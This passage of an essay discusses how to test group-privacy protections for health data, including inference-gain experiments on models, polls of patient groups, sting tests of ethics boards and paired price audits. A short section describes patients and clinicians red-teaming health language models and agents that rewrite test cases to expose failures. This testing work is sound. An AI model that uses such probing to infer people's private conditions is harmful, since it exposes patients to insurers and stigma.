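McKay and colleagues would combine public panels with two bodies that already oversee British medical research, patient groups and data access committees. Patient groups stay together for years and can follow a project from start to finish, but their members are disproportionately white, older and middle-class. Data access committees decide which researchers may use a database, but often have only one or two lay members. For group inferences, a public panel could rule out purposes such as setting insurance prices, even if none of its members were carriers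 who might be charged more. Patients could advise the committee on particular studies and explain why one that looks harmless to everyone else would expose them.

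## How could these protections be tested?

A registry, data trust or citizens' panel can have excellent rules and still protect nobody. Testing one means checking four separate claims: that the safeguard limits what outsiders can infer, that the representatives decide as informed members of the group would, that the committee turns down harmful uses of the data, and that fewer people are harmed as a result. Any of these can be true while the others are false, so each needs its own test, with failure defined in advance.

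| Claim | Test | Measure | Failure | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safeguard limits inference | Train or prompt a model with and without the group's data | Inference gain on non-contributing members | The gain could exceed a limit the group has set | A 2014 study of a social network |
| The representative speaks for members | Poll informed members and compare the result with the decision | Agreement, overall and in each subgroup | Most members, or most of an exposed subgroup, disagree | The survey on the Navajo moratorium |
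| The gatekeeper refuses harmful uses | Send a committee harmful and harmless requests | Harmful requests approved, harmless ones refused | Either rate exceeds an agreed limit | An undercover test of ethics boards |
| Fewer people are harmed | Send companies matched pairs of customers | Gap in prices, adverts or decisions | The gap narrows no more than it does elsewhere | Audits of racial discrimination in hiring |

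Nobody seems to have run all four on one safeguard. The designs are proposals that combine methods from studies which each did a part.

### Does the safeguard limit inference?

The firm in the registry example could have built a model to predict who was a carrier before it saw the registry's records, using published research and its own customer file. Suppose the model found 50% of carriers before it was trained on the registry's data and 80% afterward, and wrongly flagged 5% of non-carriers both times.

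| | Without the registry's data | With the registry's data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry members flagged | 100 | 160 | 60 |
| Carriers outside the registry flagged | 400 | 640 | 240 |
| Non-carriers flagged | 4,950 | 4,950 | 0 |
| Chance that a flagged person is a carrier | 9% | 14% | 5 points |

The inference gain is 30 percentage points, or 300 more carriers identified, 240 of whom never joined the registry. This comparison is valid only if the false alarm rate stays the same, because a model can find more carriers just by flagging more people.

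To test a safeguard, such as adding noise to the records, the testers would train a third model on the protected data. If it found 78% of carriers, the safeguard would have removed only 2 of the 30 percentage points.

Testers cannot remove what a language model has already learned about the group from the rest of the internet, but they can run the same model on the same people with and without the group's material in the prompt. The published inference benchmarks do not make this comparison.

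Showing that a gain is small takes more people than one might expect. If the testers run both models on the same n carriers, and the models disagree about a share d of them, then a measured gain near zero has a margin of error of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

If the models disagree about one carrier in ten, a margin of 5 points requires testing 154 carriers from outside the registry. With only 50, the margin is about 9 points, so even if the measured gain is zero, the true gain could be large enough to expose 70 of the 800 outsiders. The safeguard should pass only if the gain plus its margin stays under the group's limit, because otherwise the smallest and sloppiest test would be the easiest to pass.

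*Online Privacy as a Collective Phenomenon* (2014) reports an early version of this test, using data from a social network with more than three million accounts. The researchers treated people who had not yet joined by a certain date as non-users, then predicted their sexual orientation from the contact lists of people who had joined. They discarded age, gender and relationship status, because a network would not have this information about a non-user. They varied the proportion of users who shared their contacts, and ran each setting ten times. The predictions improved as the network grew and as more of its users shared their contacts.

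The researchers got the true answers from profiles the non-users later created, so they didn't have to ask anyone. But people who join late may differ from people who never join, whom a group safeguard is meant to protect.

Samples of paid volunteers also underrepresent some groups. In the Priva-See test, 8.6% of participants were 65 or older, compared with 22.9% of American adults, according to Radway and colleagues. A gain measured on such a sample could be badly wrong for glaucoma or heart disease, which are more common in older people.

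### Does the representative speak for members?

A poll can show whether a representative's decision matches what members want. For a random sample, a margin of 5 points requires

$$n_0 = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.05^2} \approx 385$$

people when the group is large. In a group of N people the number falls to about n₀ / (1 + (n₀ − 1)/N), since each answer covers a bigger share of the group.

| Group | Size | Answers needed |
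|---|---|---|
| A town's diabetics | 10,000 | 370 |
| All carriers in the example | 1,000 | 278 |
| A small patient association | 300 | 169 |
| The registry's members | 200 | 132 |
| A subgroup of the association | 40 | 37 |

Small groups are hard to poll because a large share of their members must respond. The association needs answers from 56% of its members, and most surveys have much lower response rates. If the members who refuse hold different views from those who answer, the result could be biased.

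The last row matters because majority support can hide a subgroup's opposition. Suppose 40 of the association's 300 members have told nobody about their condition, and only 20% of them would license the data, while 78% of the other 260 would. Overall support is 70%, so a representative who signs the licence appears to have a clear mandate. A random sample of 169 would include only about 23 of the 40, so the estimate of their support would have a margin of error of roughly 13 points. The pollsters should therefore try to ask all 40.

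Members also need to understand what they are judging. *Beyond PII* (2025) describes a survey of 240 American adults who looked at harmless-seeming texts and estimated whether a language model could infer eight private attributes from them. They did little better than chance, and when they rewrote the texts to block the inference, they succeeded in only 28% of cases. People who can't foresee an inference can't say much about whether they would permit it, so a poll should first show them one. It could present a shopping record, the model's guess, and what a heart clinic and an insurer would each do with it. Giving this briefing to a random half of the sample would show how far information changes opinions.

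Pollsters should also ask people who did not give data. *Insights from an experiment crowdsourcing data from thousands of US Amazon users* (2024) asked participants to share their purchase histories and then asked what others should be allowed to do with such data. Those who agreed to share were more favourable on every question than those who declined, but agreeing to share did not mean approving of every use. Women were more likely than men to share their data but less likely to support companies selling it. Younger people were less likely to share but more accepting of how the data might be used.

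The survey on the Navajo moratorium comes closest to this test, because it compared a tribal government's policy with what citizens wanted. It received 690 answers, which would give a margin of error under 4 percentage points for a random sample, but its sample was not random. No study seems to compare patient organisations' decisions about data with their members' views.

A mismatch between a representative's decision and the members' poll answers does not prove that she is a bad representative, because she may know something they don't. She should get a chance to explain her decision, and the pollsters should then ask the members again. If informed members still disagree after hearing her reasons, she is not representing their views.

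### Would the committee refuse a harmful request?

The US Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, once tested three independent research ethics boards by sending them a plan for a fake study. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes how the office's investigators invented a company, a researcher with a forged medical licence and a device to help women heal after surgery. The device matched several examples of "significant risk" in the drug regulator's guidance.

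One of the three boards approved the plan unanimously after minor edits and described it in its minutes as "probably very safe". The investigators had told this board that the regulator had already cleared the device, which a search of a public database would have disproved. An employee of another board called the same plan "junk", and a member of the third said it was the riskiest thing they had ever seen there. The investigators also set up a fake board and advertised "Fast Approval!", and a real company asked it to approve a new site for trials involving invasive surgery.

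Boards can clearly give opposite answers to the same request. But one approval in three attempts is compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%, and the investigators chose boards that required little paperwork. They also sent no harmless requests, so a board that refused everything would have looked perfect. And they tested for physical danger to participants, which ethics boards are at least supposed to look for.

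In a better test for group harm, the committee would first agree to receive some fake requests over the coming year without knowing which ones were fake. Patients and researchers would write these requests together and sort them into harmful and harmless before sending any. Some should come in pairs, such as a study of whether carriers take their medicine and a nearly identical study with an insurer as a silent partner.

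Some harmful requests should also hide their purpose, because real ones do. In the emails McIntire quotes, one of Bryan Pesta's collaborators suggested they could get away with a lot "if we mask the nature of the study with usual medical terms".

If a committee refuses all 30 harmful requests in a test, its true rate of approving such requests could still be nearly 10%. With 60 harmful requests, all refused, it could still be as high as about 5%. Adding 60 harmless requests would bring the test to 120, more than many committees receive in a year. In *Achieving Procedural Parity in Managing Access to Genomic and Related Health Data* (Lawson, Rahimzadeh and colleagues, 2024), 57% of the 35 committee members surveyed said their committee received fewer than ten requests a month. Sending the same 20 requests to many committees would be more practical, though it would measure the system rather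 than any one committee.

In the same survey, 41% of these members said their committee needed unanimous agreement, 41% said it needed a majority, and 15% said the chair decided. The choice of rule can matter a great deal. In a hypothetical committee of five, each member independently spots a harmful request 70% of the time and wrongly objects to a harmless one 10% of the time.

| Rule | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests refused |
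|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 30% | 10% |
| A majority must approve | 16% | 1% |
| All five must approve | 0.2% | 41% |

Real committee members talk to each other, so their mistakes are not independent and the differences would be smaller. Still, a test that sent only harmful requests would make the unanimous committee look very good, because it would not show that the committee also turns away two in five useful studies.

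A test would probably find many problems to correct. In the survey by Lawson and colleagues, 37% of members said their committee rarely or never checks the original consent form, and 29% said disagreement within the committee about what the data terms allow was a common cause of delay. The answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited some of the members from a working group they led.

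Software for overseeing data use has been partly tested. The Data Use Oversight System, from the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, attaches standard codes to each dataset's permitted uses and to each request's purpose, then checks whether they fit. *Empirical validation of an automated approach to data use oversight* (2021) reports that the system agreed with the human committee in every case. Rahimzadeh, Lawson and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Algorithms to Improve Decision-Making Workflows for Genomic Data Access and Management*, give the number of cases as 51.

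Agreement between the software and the committee doesn't show that either was right. The software checks the purpose that the applicant states, so a misleading application that fools the committee will also fool the software. Rahimzadeh and colleagues accept that people should handle requests that could harm communities. Committee members interviewed for *A qualitative interview study to determine barriers and facilitators* (Rahimzadeh, Baek and colleagues, 2024) also rejected full automation and valued community members' judgement on sensitive reuse.

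Counting past incidents is a poor substitute for testing these protections. The US National Institutes of Health has approved more than 92,000 requests for genetic data since 2007, and McIntire found records of at least 63 improper releases, unapproved uses or security lapses. That is about 7 per 10,000 approvals, but the true rate may be higher. The Government Accountability Office said in 2025 that the agency lacked the resources to monitor downloads properly and might be missing violations that researchers don't report.

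### What happens after approval

Data can also leak from projects that deserved approval. In April 2026 someone offered data from UK Biobank, which holds health and genetic records on half a million British volunteers, for sale on the Chinese marketplace Xianyu. An oversight committee traced three listings to projects UK Biobank had approved (UK Biobank, 2026). In two of them, someone who was not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account. The platform let researchers download their results, and nobody checked whether the files contained participants' records. The committee believes no data were sold.

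This leak also matters for groups, because a buyer could have trained models on half a million people's data without asking any committee. UK Biobank closed the platform until it could check what leaves it. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that the platform would reopen in stages, with closer vetting of researchers and institutions and more active monitoring.

Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that oversight has to continue after a committee gives approval. *Characterizing core outcomes of responsible stewardship for human genomic data* recommends periodic audits of how researchers use data and whether committees decide consistently. Cloud platforms make both kinds of audit easier because they can log all activity.

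A test could ask someone with an approved account to try to smuggle out a file of invented participants. It should also include an attempt to export a trained model, because a check only for participants' records would probably let through a model that detects carriers. Such a model contains no records, but it is what an insurer would want.

### Patients as testers

A patient, Andrea Downing, has already found a flaw of this kind, which exposed the members of her Facebook support group. *Patient Participation in AI for Health Curriculum* (Ostherr, Huang and colleagues, 2025) recounts that she found it by studying the site's programming interfaces, browser plug-ins and developer tools.

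Downing called for patients to form red teams, groups that attack a system to find its faults, to test medical AI. The proposal came in *They deployed Health AI on us*, a talk at the hacker conference DEF CON that was closer to a manifesto than a study.

Most red-teaming of health AI relies on clinicians. At MLHC's 2024 workshop *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* in Toronto, small groups that included clinicians spent an afternoon looking for faults in language models. *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* describes AI agents that keep rewriting test cases to expose failures in privacy, bias, robustness and accuracy, and validates this method against board-certified clinicians.

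A doctor knows the symptoms of a condition, but someone who lives with it knows which errands, excuses and holiday plans give it away. To test whether this knowledge helps, researchers could have patients and clinicians each write 50 ordinary messages that they think reveal the condition, run both sets through the same model, and count the correct guesses that only the patients' messages produced. Nobody seems to have tried this.

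### Are fewer people harmed?

A safeguard can pass every other test and still change nothing for the people it is supposed to protect. Researchers can check for this with a method from studies of discrimination, sending an organisation two applicants who differ in one respect and comparing the responses. For a 2004 paper, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 invented CVs to employers in Boston and Chicago. CVs with white-sounding names got about 50% more calls than similar CVs with Black-sounding names.

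A 2015 study by Amit Datta, Michael Tschantz and Anupam Datta came closer to testing group inference. They used software to imitate people browsing the web, and found that visiting pages about substance abuse changed the adverts Google showed but not the settings page where Google listed its conclusions about a user. Paired tests can therefore detect an inference that a company doesn't disclose.

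To test the safeguard for carriers of the variant, auditors would create pairs of customer profiles that are alike except that one has the shopping habits the model associates with the variant. They would collect insurance quotes for both profiles before and after the safeguard begins, and do the same in a region without it. Suppose the gap between the monthly quotes falls from £12 to £5 in the protected region and from £12 to £10 in the other. The safeguard would account for £5 of the £7 fall, since the other £2 would have happened anyway.

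This test needs a lot of quotes. If the price difference within a pair typically varies by £20, 100 pairs in each region and period would give a margin of error of about £8, too wide to distinguish a £5 effect from zero. The auditors would need about 250 pairs in each region and period, or 1,000 pairs in total.

Invented customers may not work for testing an insurer that buys shopping data, because the insurer will find no history for a person who does not exist. The auditors might need real volunteers. A regulator with legal powers can learn more. The Dutch data protection authority was able to examine how the tax office used nationality, whereas a test with a pair of invented parents would have shown only that one family had more trouble than the other.

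Audits of quotes and adverts also miss stigma, because it involves no transaction to check. For the papers that misused American children's data, one modest measure would be to ask the main chatbots the same questions about race and intelligence each month and count the answers that cite those papers.

### What the tests put at risk

Testing whether the registry's data would expose carriers means training a model to detect carriers and running it on people, so the test creates the kind of tool it is meant to warn about. The testers can limit the harm by using only consenting volunteers, deleting the model afterwards, and publishing how much the data improves detection but not which features reveal carriers. Auditors checking prices would need to know those features, so they would have to receive them in confidence.

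It is hard to find out who is actually a carrier without intruding on people. Only 0.8% of the people outside the registry are carriers, so finding 154 of them by random genetic testing would mean testing about 19,000 people. Those who learned they were carriers would need counselling, and in some countries might have to tell an insurer. A clinic's patient list would be much cheaper, but it would miss carriers who don't know their status.

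Testing a review board by deception can also harm the people in its studies. Coast IRB in Colorado, the board that approved the fake device, announced that it would close once other boards had taken over its studies, according to Relias Media's *IRB seals fate by approving fake protocol in federal sting*. The board may have deserved to close, but the people in those studies had done nothing wrong. A test that the board agrees to in advance avoids this problem but puts its members on their guard. Companies usually haven't agreed to be audited. In a case brought by researchers who study online discrimination, a US federal court ruled in 2020 that merely breaking a website's terms of service is not a crime under the main federal hacking law, though companies can still block such researchers.

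A passed test also goes out of date as new models appear. Kifer and colleagues point out that testing can expose a broken guarantee but cannot in general prove that a guarantee holds, even for differential privacy, which has a precise definition. A limit on inference gain has no such definition, so a pass covers only the models that the testers tried. UK Biobank's oversight committee sensibly wants its planned research on re-identification to allow for the next generation of AI models, but nobody can test those models until they exist.

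Progress in AI can even improve the score. Suppose that in three years a model trained without the registry's data finds 75% of carriers, and one trained with it still finds 80%. The inference gain has dropped from 30 points to 5, so the registry passes easily, although people who have never seen its records can now find 250 more carriers. Testers should therefore publish both detection rates along with the gain, name the model they used, and repeat the test when a much stronger one appears.
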